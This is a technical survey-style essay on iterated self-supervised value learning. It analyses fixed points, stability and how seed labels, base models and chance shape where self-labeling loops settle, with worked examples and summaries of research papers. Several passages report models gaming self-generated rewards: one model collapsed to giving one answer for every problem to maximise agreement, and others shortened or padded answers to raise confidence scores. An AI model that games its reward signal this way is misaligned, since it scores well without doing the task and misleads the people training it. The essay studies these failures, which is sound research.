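# Fixed points of iterated self-supervised value learning and what selects among them

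## The training loop, its fixed points and the meaning of seed data

Iterated self-supervised value learning trains a machine-learning system on value judgments that are mostly its own. People first give it a small number of labeled judgments, such as whether an act was fair or which of two pieces of advice was better. The system learns from these, judges new cases, trains on its own verdicts, and repeats the cycle many times. What does the system value once further rounds stop changing it, and would different first examples have led it to different values?

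"Iterated self-supervised value learning" is a description, not the name of an established field, and the relevant work is scattered. Statisticians have long studied self-training, in which a classifier labels its own data. Language-model researchers write about self-rewarding and self-improving models, and about "model collapse", the loss of quality and variety when generative models learn from their own output. Reflective equilibrium is a related idea in philosophy, in which a person revises judgments and principles in light of each other until they agree. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the language-model work and describes a future in which humans "only bootstrap the system".

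These literatures on machines share a self-labeling loop, in which training repeats in rounds and the learner produces or selects the labels for its next round. The labeled judgments or demonstrations that start the loop are its seed data.

### Training vocabulary and the missing answer key

A language model begins with pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. The base model is the pretrained model before it sees the seed data. It is already a policy: for each prompt x, it gives a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses, and each update makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

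Preference training usually includes a brake. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes the goal as finding the policy that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward is a score for how good a response is. The KL divergence, the sum over responses of π log(π/π_ref), measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and is zero when the two are identical. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

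In a loop, a lot hangs on which model serves as the reference. If the base model keeps that role in every round, the penalty is an anchor, something that ties the learner to a point outside its own latest output. If the reference moves up to the newest version each round, the penalty shortens each step but puts no limit on the total distance. Two of the studies that matter most here use the moving kind: Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, and, in their experiments with continual preference training, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

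"Value" here means a moral or practical principle, as it does in discussions of AI alignment. In reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert notes that papers often use both senses without separating them.

When a model trains on its own solutions to sums, a program can check each answer and discard the wrong ones, and this check stays the same as the model changes. No such program exists for value judgments. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where no fact settles which is better in the way that a fact settles who is president. Even in carefully collected preference data, the "chosen" response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be poor.

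So a judge has to stand in for the answer key. The judge is whatever scores or selects the outputs for the next round, whether a person, a fixed model or the learner itself. Even if moral facts exist, a judge is still needed in practice, because nobody has an instrument that measures them. The missing answer key also limits how useful some existing theory is here. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025) derives bounds on how badly a model that picks its own training data can perform beyond that data. These bounds assume that the wider population has correct labels, which is in dispute for values.

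### The loop as a map

The loop's state at round t consists of the policy, the judge and the current training data. One round runs as follows.

1. Generate: the policy produces responses to a batch of prompts.
2. Label or select: the judge labels the responses, scores them or picks among them. The result, plus any older data that the designers keep, becomes the new training set.
3. Train: fine-tuning on that set yields the next policy.
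4. Repeat: if the learner is its own judge, the judge has now changed as well.

The whole round is a function F that maps each state to the next. A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged. It is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop ends there.

Tracking a single number is enough to show how differently loops can behave. Suppose a model answers questions of one kind, each offering a safe and a risky option, and let p be the share of its answers that favor the risky one. We can compare three ways of making the next round's labels.

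Here, p is the share of the model's answers that are risky before a round of training. In a mixed loop, a fifth of each training set consists of fixed outside labels, 30% of them risky, and the rest are the model's own answers, so the share after one round is 0.8p + 0.06. In a majority loop, the model answers each question three times and keeps the majority verdict, so the new share is 3p² − 2p³. In a copying loop, the model learns to reproduce its own answers exactly, so the share stays at p.

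| Loop | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Mixed | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Majority | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Majority | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Copying | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Copying | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The mixed loop has one fixed point, 0.30, and converges to it from any starting value. The majority loop has three fixed points, at 0, 1/2 and 1. A model that starts below 1/2 ends up always cautious and one that starts above 1/2 ends up always bold, so two models that start close together on either side of 1/2 end up at opposite extremes. In the copying loop, every value of p is a fixed point and none is stable. Real copying uses a finite sample, so a model at 0.55 that draws 100 answers may easily get 50 or 60 risky ones, and nothing in the loop then moves it back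 towards 0.55.

These cases differ in the slope of the map at their fixed points. Near a fixed point, one round multiplies a small disturbance by roughly the slope there. In the mixed loop the slope is 0.8, so disturbances fade. In the majority loop it is 0 at both extremes and 1.5 at one half, so disturbances fade at the extremes and grow at the halfway point, which separates the two basins. In the copying loop the slope is exactly 1, so a disturbance stays about the same size.

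For a policy with billions of parameters, the single slope becomes a matrix of slopes (the Jacobian), and a fixed point is stable if the matrix's norm there is below 1. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved a result of this kind in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, for models that retrain on a mixture of real data and their own output. If the model class can match the real data exactly, their condition is fewer than one synthetic item for every two real ones. The proof covers only models that start within some basin around the best fit, and it doesn't show how wide that basin is.

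### Contraction, and what contracts

A stronger condition rules out rival endpoints altogether. Suppose there is a number k below 1 such that, for any two states, one round brings them to at most k times their previous distance:

distance(F(s), F(s′)) ≤ k · distance(s, s′)

Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point, provided the space of states has no missing limit points. The loop approaches it from every starting state, and after t rounds the remaining distance is at most kᵗ times the original distance. The mixed loop meets the contraction condition with k = 0.8. The majority loop fails it because states near one half move apart, and the copying loop fails it because k would have to be 1.

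Fu and colleagues study a loop in which the model's own confidence is the reward, and they prove that dependence on the initial model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The quantity that contracts in their proof is the average of 1/(probability of the model's top answer), which measures how sure the model is of its top answer, regardless of which answer that is. Its contraction therefore doesn't imply that the starting point stops affecting which answer the model settles on. In the majority loop, for example, the starts at 0.45 and 0.55 both have a top answer with probability 0.55, so both score 1.82 on this measure. Both scores fall to 1, which is complete certainty, but the two runs end with opposite values.

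### Why a unique endpoint can still depend on the seed

Even if a loop contracts in full, policy and data together, the seed data can still make a difference, and reciprocal learning shows why.

*Reciprocal Learning* (Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer, 2024) uses the term "reciprocal learning" for any algorithm that fits a model to data and then alters the data according to the fit. Self-training is one example. Others are active learning, where the model selects which cases to have labeled, and bandit algorithms, which choose actions and learn from the payoffs. The state consists of the fitted parameters and the training sample. A rule called the sample adaption function maps each state to the next sample.

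Their main theorem covers loops that remove data as well as add them. Let L be the most the new sample can change per unit of change in the previous model and sample. The loop converges to a unique pair of model and data if L ≤ 1/(1 + B/γ), where B limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change and γ is the minimum curvature of that loss. B is never smaller than γ, so this condition requires L to be at most one half. Loops that only add data never converge in this sense because the sample keeps growing, but the model might still converge.

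These conditions are hard to meet. The loss must curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Logistic regression fails this requirement without an added penalty, and the training losses of large neural networks are much further from meeting it. Rodemann and colleagues also assume the bound on L when they apply the theorem to particular algorithms. They prove that soft labels (probabilities in place of yes or no), together with randomized or regularized selection, make L finite, but not that they make it small. A loop that swaps one random item in a sample of 100 keeps 99% of the old sample, so two different samples stay almost as far apart as they were. Such a loop may well settle, but this theorem does not prove that it will.

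Even if the conditions of Banach's theorem hold, the fixed point can depend on the seed labels, because they are part of the map F, just as the loss function is. In Rodemann and colleagues' pseudo-code for self-training with removal, the loop removes only items that began without a label, so the seed labels stay in the training set permanently. The theorem guarantees that all starting states converge to the same fixed point under one map, but changing the seed labels creates a new map with its own unique fixed point. In the mixed loop, for example, if the outside labels are the seed data, the endpoint equals the risky share among the seed labels, and the initial p has no effect on it.

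The general version of their framework removes items at random, so the seed labels can disappear. If the loop starts with 100 seed labels and replaces one random item per round, fewer than one of the originals remains on average after 500 rounds. In this version the seed is only part of the starting state, so a true contraction would erase its influence. Under the same theorem, then, whether the seed is decisive or irrelevant depends on which items the loop may delete. Rodemann and colleagues leave to future work how far a slightly different initial sample would move the endpoint.

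Keeping seed labels in the training set doesn't guarantee that the final model will match them. Suppose a fifth of the training set is seed labels and the rest is majority verdicts. If 30% of the seed labels are risky, the model ends up picking the risky option about 7% of the time, wherever it starts. If 40% are risky, there are two stable endpoints, near 10% and 78%, and a base model ends at the higher one if it starts out picking the risky option more than about 61% of the time.

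### Three things called "the start"

People often conflate the seed data, the base model and the random seed when they claim that a loop does or does not depend on its start. The random seed, which is unrelated to the seed data, is the number that determines a program's random draws, such as which responses it samples and the order in which it trains on them.

Roe and colleagues fine-tune an initial model on a few examples of some trait, such as superstitious optimism or flattery of the user, then sample responses, train on those, and repeat. In their supervised version, each round trains the initial model afresh on the latest responses. The initial model is therefore part of the map, while the seed examples influence later rounds only through the first batch of responses. In their continual preference training, each round continues from the previous round's model. This change affects the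 outcome, as traits reliably grew stronger when training continued from the previous model but mostly did not when each round restarted from the initial one.

Chance had a large effect on whether a trait grew. Roe and colleagues took four supervised runs in which a trait had grown and repeated each ten times with the same seeded model, changing only the later random draws. The growth recurred in five of ten repeats for flattery and in none for superstitious optimism. When they also retrained the seeded model with a new random seed, the growth did not recur in any repeat of the four runs. They also found that increasing the seed examples from 24 to 26 turned growth into decay. The two extra examples may have had little to do with that change, because a new random seed alone can turn growth into decay when the training set has 30 or 40 responses per round.

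A run that settles smoothly is no evidence that other runs would settle in the same place. Rodemann and colleagues trained a classifier to spot forged banknotes from mostly unlabeled data. Their regularized selection rule made the parameters steadier within a run but made the results vary more across 40 restarts.

Several factors could determine the endpoint of a value-learning loop. The seed labels may determine which basin the loop enters, or may keep influencing it by staying in the data. The base model's inductive bias, its tendency to draw conclusions that the data don't settle, may lead runs with quite different seed labels to the same verdicts. The judge may reward one kind of answer until few others remain, an anchor may hold the learner near outside data or near the base model, and chance may decide whatever the other factors leave open. These factors can also act together, which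 makes a single run nearly useless for telling them apart. A fair test of the seed labels' influence would train the same base model on opposite seed labels under the same judge, repeat each version with many random seeds, and check whether the endpoints differ by more than the random seeds alone produce.

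## When the model's own confidence is the reward

The simplest self-labeling loop uses no outside data and no separate judge. The model answers a question, and the reward for each answer is the log-probability the model assigns to it. Any seed labels affect the loop only by shaping the initial model. Fu and colleagues study this loop, which has an exact solution when there is no sampling error. A model that scores its answers against written principles is a harder case, because the principles add a standard other than likelihood.

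### Each round raises the probabilities to a power

Let π_t(y) be the probability of response y to a given question after t rounds. The model at round t supplies both the reward and the reference for the KL penalty, so the next policy is the distribution π that maximizes

average of log π_t(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_t)

where the average runs over responses drawn from π. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

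log π(y) = (1 + 1/β) · log π_t(y) + constant

One round therefore raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. After T rounds, the policy is the initial policy raised to the power (1 + 1/β)^T and rescaled in the same way.

Here β multiplies the penalty, as in Lambert's formula. Fu and colleagues divide the penalty by β in their stated objective, which gives the powers 1 + β and (1 + β)^T, but multiply it by β in their training loss and proof. The two conventions agree at β = 1.

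Suppose the model is asked what to do about a colleague's small expense fraud. The initial model answers "report it" with probability 0.5, "talk to the colleague first" with 0.3 and "say nothing" with 0.2. At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1.

| Rounds | Report it | Talk first | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
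| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The odds of "report it" over "talk first" start at 5 to 3 and reach about 60 to 1. The order of the three answers never changes, because raising positive numbers to the same positive power preserves their ranking.

### Where the loop settles

At a fixed point, raising the probabilities to the power and rescaling leaves them unchanged. This happens only if all the answers with nonzero probability have the same probability, so the fixed points are the uniform distributions over nonempty subsets of the answers. With three possible answers, there are seven fixed points. Three put all the probability on one answer, three split it equally between two, and one splits it equally among all three.

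The only stable fixed points are those where the model is certain of one answer. At β = 1, a model that is 99% sure of an answer becomes 99.99% sure after one round. Near-ties also move toward certainty. If two answers start at 0.501 and 0.499, the leader has a probability of about 0.98 after ten rounds.

The basin of attraction of certainty in an answer is the set of starting distributions in which that answer is the most probable. Seed labels therefore affect the endpoint only if they change which answer is most probable when the loop begins. With two possible answers, raising one from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the endpoint, but the loop erases the effect of raising it from 0.1 to 0.4. When the seed labels don't change which answer is most probable, the base model's inductive bias determines the endpoint.

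Keeping the initial model as the reference in every round makes this loop less extreme. If the reward still comes from the latest model, then by the same algebra the total power e changes to 1 + e/β each round. For β above 1, the power settles at β/(β − 1), so at β = 2 the probabilities in the example would settle at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At β = 1 or below, the power would grow without limit. The fixed reference can keep the model from becoming certain, but it doesn't change which answer is most likely.

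### Sharpening, and why it might help

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of process sharpening, since it shifts probability toward the answers that are already most likely under the model. They give a computational explanation of why this can improve a model, even though training on its own output can't add information. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely of all possible responses can be intractable, and sharpening makes that response easy to produce.

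Huang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest next word at each step. On one mathematics benchmark, a model's correct solutions tended to have higher log-probabilities than its incorrect ones.

Sharpening is useful because of that correlation. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that the gain in true reward depends on how true reward and log-probability vary together. Researchers can measure this for arithmetic, but they have no answer key for values, and a verdict may have high probability merely because it is common in the pretraining text.

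The reward may also favor a verdict because of how the model words it. Suppose the model writes short essays that end in "permissible" or "wrong". Ten different essays for "permissible" have a probability of 6% each, while one stock essay for "wrong" has 20% and four others have 5% each. "Permissible" leads by 60 to 40. If a round of training squares each essay's probability and rescales the total to 100%, "wrong" leads by 58 to 42 after one round. Repeated rounds select the response that was most likely at the start, which may not contain the verdict that was most likely. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) instead applies the power to the total probability of each final answer, which would keep "permissible" in front.

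Experiments show that a confidence reward can end up depending mainly on how answers are worded. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using several measures of its own confidence as the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, made the answers too short. Rewarding the average log-probability per word led the model to pad its answers with repetition.

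### What fades in Fu and colleagues' theorem

The exact solution assumes unlimited data, whereas Fu and colleagues analyze training on n sampled pairs of responses per round. The quantity that contracts in their proof is the policy condition number, κ, which is the average of 1/(probability of the top response). In the expense-fraud example, κ falls from 2 to 1.02 in three rounds. It can be much larger for longer responses. If the likeliest response has 100 words and each has a probability of 0.9 given the words before it, κ is above 37,000.

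Fu and colleagues first prove a limit on what a single round can do. In the worst case, whatever the algorithm, the new model gives its top response a probability of 1/2 or less on a share of questions that is at least of order

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

where κ₀ is the initial condition number and |Π| is the number of models the learner can choose from. If κ₀ is about as large as n, one round can't be relied on. The threshold of 1/2 matters because greedy decoding always finds a response whose probability is above it, as Huang and colleagues proved.

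Their main theorem covers T rounds. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of questions on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The theorem has three main assumptions. Realizability means that the learner can represent the exact optimum of each round. Minimum confidence means that the top response has a probability of at least c on every question in every round. Positive margin means that the top response's log-probability always exceeds the runner-up's by at least γ. The initial condition number κ₀ appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with T. With 10,000 samples per round and c = 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3.

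Only the initial spread of probability fades in this way. The paper's equations imply several limits that Fu and colleagues don't state. One is that, in the exact solution, the initial model's most probable response to each question remains the most probable, however long the loop runs.

An intermediate step in the proof suggests that this mostly holds with finite samples too. The step bounds the share of questions on which a new model gives the previous model's top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. The top answer stays the same wherever it keeps more than half the probability, so the sum of these bounds over all rounds limits the share of questions on which it ever changes.

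The constants c and γ also depend on the starting point. In the exact solution, the top probability and the margin both grow from round to round, so their lowest values are the initial ones, and these stay in the bound however many rounds are run. Since c is a minimum that includes the initial model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent one, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

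The exact solution amplifies whichever answer leads at the start, good or bad, so it doesn't support Fu and colleagues' claim that their result guards against a flawed initial model amplifying its own biases.

### How chance can change the winner

A real training round fits the model to a finite sample, so it misses its target slightly. For two competing answers, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) then follow

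new log-odds = (1 + 1/β) · old log-odds + error

When two answers have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the log-odds are 0.04. With β = 1, an exact round would double them to 0.08, but an error of −0.1 makes them −0.02. The other answer now leads, and later rounds enlarge its lead. After five exact rounds the log-odds would have reached 1.28, and the same error would no longer change which answer leads. Chance can therefore decide which answer wins a near-tie, mostly in the first few rounds. The theorem's bound is also weakest for near-ties, because it grows in proportion to 1/γ.

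The risk is greater when training reinforces whichever answer wins a vote among the model's own answers, as in the majority loop. The proof in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that about 2·log(1/δ)/Δ² samples are enough to identify the model's most likely answer with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers. If those probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, about 15,000 samples are enough for 95% reliability. With 100 samples, the less likely answer gets more votes about 38% of the time.

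A clear favorite is much more likely to keep its lead. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, analyze voting on a single question under an idealized update. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.75 has at least a 98% chance of remaining the favorite through ten rounds of 32 samples. For an answer that starts at 0.55, their formula gives a lower bound of only about 1%, although the true chance is higher because every vote the answer wins strengthens it. Drawing more samples makes the result more repeatable but doesn't make the favorite more likely to be right. If the favorite is wrong, more samples entrench it, as *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also points out.

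He and colleagues tested whether initial favorites persist by training a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, the answer from greedy decoding switched between right and wrong. Two of these switches fit the exact solution better than they first appear to, because the greedy answer was wrong at the start but the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct. Training therefore moved the model toward a response that already had a high reward.

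### When many questions share one model

The exact solution treats each question separately, but a language model answers all questions with the same parameters, so training on one question can change the model's most probable answer to another. This link between questions is a side effect of sharing parameters, whereas methods that choose labels for mutual coherence link questions on purpose.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models this effect for majority-vote rewards. Each of N questions has two possible answers, and its log-odds are the sum of its own parameter and a multiple of a parameter shared by all questions, such as a general tendency to say yes. Each question's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from every question. With more questions, each question's favored answer takes longer to become fixed,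 so a small drift in the shared parameter has more time to grow. Above a critical number of questions, the drift flips the weaker side and every question ends with the same answer.

In one set of Ding's simulations, half the questions favored one answer 62 to 38, and the rest favored the other answer by the same margin. The critical number of questions was about 536. At 584 questions, runs that differed only in sampling noise reached different outcomes. When every question started with a favorite above about 79%, no favorite flipped.

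Language models show a similar collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model by majority vote on about 17,400 competition problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels, then began to fall after 400 to 600 steps. The model eventually gave nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns a perfect score for agreement. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently went wrong.

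To test whether the shared parameter causes the collapse, Ding trained small networks to compare two sums of digits. Networks built without a shared direction never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added one back. High initial confidence protected these networks less than the simple model predicts, with 17 of 42 runs collapsing in a group that should have been safe according to that model.

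A value learner's final verdict on one question can therefore depend on which other questions are in the training set. A model that starts by approving of some acts and condemning others could end up approving of them all. Rewarding a balanced mix of answers doesn't reliably prevent this kind of failure. When Ding added such a reward, the networks stopped giving one answer to everything, but they settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and their accuracy still fell to chance.

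## Training on pseudo-labels: what the theory proves about the starting point

In the self-training that statisticians study, a model first trains on a few labeled examples, whose labels are called seed labels. It then assigns pseudo-labels to a larger unlabeled set, and the next model trains on these as if they were true. How much the seed labels matter depends on the task. In the best-understood classification problems, they determine only which of two mirror-image endpoints the process reaches. In regression, where the model predicts a score, their influence gradually fades unless the designers include them in every round.

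### Two clusters and their mirror image

Suppose each piece of advice is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points form two round clusters of equal size, with frank advice centered at μ and flattering advice at −μ. A linear classifier with direction b accepts the points on b's side of the origin and rejects the rest. If frank advice is the better kind, the best classifier has b pointing along μ.

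Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, analyze a simple update for this setting. The current classifier labels every point +1 or −1, and the next classifier is the average of the points, each multiplied by its label. With unlimited unlabeled data, their result reduces to

new direction = (2a − 1) · μ + k · b

where a is the share of points that the current classifier labels correctly, b is its direction (scaled to length 1) and k is a positive number. If a is above one half, the first term pulls the classifier toward μ. If a is below one half, the same term pushes it toward −μ.

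The table tracks two classifiers, one that starts slightly better than chance and one that starts slightly worse. The cluster centers lie at distance 1 from the origin, and the points scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.75 in every direction. The clusters overlap, so no linear classifier can exceed 91% accuracy.

| Rounds | Correct, first classifier | Correct, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
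| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% |
| 4 | 91% | 9% |

The second classifier separates the same two clusters as the first, but it labels flattery as good. Nothing in the unlabeled data distinguishes the two outcomes. Both are stable, and the loop's starting accuracy determines which one it reaches, with the boundary at exactly one half. Seed labels that start the loop at 55% therefore lead to the same endpoint as seed labels that start it at 85%.

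Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, prove a similar result for a method closer to ordinary machine learning, where the classifier takes many small gradient steps on its own pseudo-labels. The result covers a broad family of round cluster shapes. If the initial classifier's error is below a constant threshold, self-training brings the error to within ε of the best possible, using a number of unlabeled examples roughly proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of dimensions. When the clusters are far enough apart, a number of labeled examples proportional to d is enough to get the initial classifier below that threshold, however small ε is.

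Here too, the training loss stays the same when every weight in the classifier changes sign. The loss depends on each point's score multiplied by its pseudo-label. Since the pseudo-label is the sign of the score, this product is the score's absolute value, which the sign change does not affect. A run that starts from the reversed classifier is therefore an exact reflection of the original run, and an initial classifier that is wrong almost everywhere ends near the reversed labeling.

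The theorem covers only initial classifiers that are already right more than 99.5% of the time, despite the words "weak learner" in the title. The constant in its bound on the initial error is R²/(72·C·U′), where C is at least 1 and the cluster's density, in any two-dimensional projection, must be at least 1/U′ everywhere within distance R of its center. The probability inside a disc of radius R is at most 1, so πR²/U′ is at most 1 and the constant is at most 1/(72π), or about 0.4%. The averaging update shows that the true basin can be far wider, but the proof for gradient training doesn't establish this.

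### Why a run can stop short

With limited data, the loop can converge well below the best accuracy. In the example above, Oymak and Gulcu's formula gives a final accuracy of about 85% when each round uses one new unlabeled point per dimension. With fewer than about 0.23 points per dimension, sampling noise outweighs the pull toward μ, and the classifier's accuracy falls to chance even if it starts out accurate.

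A common remedy is to discard points on which the classifier has low confidence, because those pseudo-labels are the least reliable. If the loop discards every point whose score is between −0.5 and 0.5, the critical amount of data falls to about 0.18 points per dimension. With one point per dimension, the endpoint rises only to about 86%.

Reusing the same unlabeled points in every round can create many fixed points, because a finite set can have many labelings that a classifier reproduces exactly after training on them. In simulations, Oymak and Gulcu found that three rounds with new points gave noticeably better accuracy than twenty rounds on one fixed set. The seed labels can have more influence when the points are reused, since they help determine which fixed point the loop reaches first.

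The seed has the most influence when no gap separates the classes. Oymak and Gulcu prove that when the two classes merge into one elongated cloud, with μ along its longest axis, fitting the pseudo-labels by least squares changes the length of the initial vector but not its direction. So every direction is a fixed point, as in the copying loop, and rejecting low-confidence points makes no difference.

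Regularization, a penalty on large weights, changes this result. With a penalty of strength λ and noise variance σ², each round multiplies the cotangent of the angle between the classifier and μ by

(1 + σ²)/σ² · (σ² + λ)/(1 + σ² + λ)

which is above 1 for any positive λ. When σ² and λ both equal 1, the factor is 4/3, and ten rounds raise the classifier's correlation with μ from 0.1 to 0.87. The penalty makes the loop turn toward the direction in which the data vary most. The seed labels then determine only which end of that axis the classifier approves.

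This helps only if the direction of greatest variation also separates the true classes. Oymak and Gulcu give an example where it doesn't: a gap separates the true classes from left to right, but a wider gap separates the points from top to bottom. Self-training without true labels splits the data at the wider gap. A collection of advice might likewise divide more sharply by topic or writing style than by whether the advice is good.

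### Expansion: how correct labels spread

Real data rarely form round clusters. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, replace that assumption with one about neighbors. Two examples are neighbors if small alterations, such as cropping an image, can make them coincide or nearly so. A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, for every set V containing at most a share a of the class,

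P(neighborhood of V) ≥ min(c · P(V), 1)

where P is probability within the class and c is above 1. Expansion rules out small islands of examples with few neighbors outside the island. A second condition, separation, requires that small alterations rarely change an example's true class. The share of examples for which they can is at most μ, which here is a probability and not a cluster center.

Training then penalizes the model for disagreeing with the pseudo-labels and for giving different answers to an example and its altered versions. Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong on some small set of examples. By expansion, this set has many neighbors with correct pseudo-labels. A model that kept the errors would either give those neighbors different answers from the set or give them the wrong label too, contradicting many correct pseudo-labels. Both options produce a higher loss than correcting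 the errors.

For this argument to work, the pseudo-labels must be wrong on less than a third of each class, and c must be above 3. The new model's error is then at most

2/(c − 1) · (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

If the pseudo-labels are wrong on 10% of each class, c is 9, and μ is 0.2%, the new error is at most about 3%. This guarantee covers the best solution of a single training problem, not a long loop.

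Another theorem by Wei and colleagues shows that when expansion and separation hold, the seed labels are needed only to say which class is which. A model trained without labels to give neighboring inputs the same answer, while using every class often enough, recovers the true classes but not their names. With two classes, the theorem on pseudo-labels also holds after the names are exchanged, so pseudo-labels that are wrong on more than two-thirds of each class lead to the reversed answer. That theorem guarantees nothing when the pseudo-labels are wrong on between one-third and two-thirds of each class.

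Independent errors can replace expansion. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) analyzes two classifiers that receive different kinds of input about the same example and label data for each other. The larger of their two errors falls geometrically to a floor if the two inputs are independent given the true label. Two copies of one language model wouldn't meet this condition because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

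### Repeated regression erases the labels

Many value learners predict a score, such as how helpful a reply is on a scale centered on zero. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, study what happens when such a model trains on its own predictions for the same inputs, a process called self-distillation. Each round finds the function f that minimizes

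average of (f(x) − y)² + c · R(f)

where y is the current label for input x, R(f) penalizes complicated functions and c sets the strength of the penalty.

The solution is easiest to see after splitting the list of labels into components, or patterns across the training inputs. Each component has a positive number d, which is large for patterns that the model fits easily and small for patterns that it can fit only with a complicated function. The inputs and the penalty determine d, and the labels have no effect on it. If z is the size of a component in the labels, its size in the fitted predictions is

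z · d/(c + d)

Each round's predictions become the next round's labels, so if c stays constant, the component shrinks by the same factor every round. The table shows the share that remains when c = 1, counting the first fit to the seed labels as round 1.

| d | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.000006 |

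If the seed labels express a broad rule with a few exceptions, and the exceptions are harder to fit, the exceptions disappear first and the rule eventually fades too. This loop fully meets the contraction condition because the difference between two sets of seed labels also shrinks every round. Its only fixed point is the function that gives every input a score of zero.

The sign of the score depends on the starting point for longer than its size does. In the table, the strongest component grows about twentyfold relative to the middle one over five rounds. If the system uses only the sign of its score, its verdicts eventually depend only on the strongest component. The seed labels determine that component's sign, much as they determine which of the two mirror-image classifiers results.

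In Mobahi and colleagues' own version, c changes from round to round. The designer sets a tolerance for the average squared error, and training finds the simplest function that meets it. As the labels shrink, the same tolerance allows a stronger penalty, so c tends to rise. After finitely many rounds, predicting zero everywhere is within the tolerance, and the model collapses to that prediction. If the tolerance is zero, the model reproduces its labels exactly, so they stay the same in every round.

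A few rounds can still help, because errors in the seed labels may lie mainly in the weak components. Mobahi and colleagues trained image classifiers for more than ten rounds and found that accuracy on new images first rose and then fell. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, derive this pattern exactly for linear regression with new inputs in each round and more dimensions than examples. Let τ be the number of dimensions per example, minus one. In a direction where the inputs have variance s, the share of the true signal that remains after the initial fit and t further rounds is

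(s/(s + τ))^(t+1)

With no signal present, the error caused by noise in the seed labels shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ per round.

Suppose there are twice as many dimensions as examples, so τ = 1. After ten further rounds, 65% of the signal in a direction with variance 25 remains, but only about 1% of the signal in a direction with variance 2. The noise error has fallen about a thousandfold. More rounds eventually remove the strong signal too, and the model again approaches zero, the loop's fixed point. The best model therefore comes from an intermediate round. Wu and colleagues also give a method for estimating the best stopping time from the original noisy labels, without a separate test set.

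How far the model moves in each round also matters. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) compares short and long runs on two clusters, using a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Short runs do best with large updates on fairly reliable, nearly yes-or-no labels, while long runs do best with soft labels and many small updates, which add little noise. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), pseudo-labels for emotion collapsed when each round lasted 50 passes through the data but converged stably with 10.

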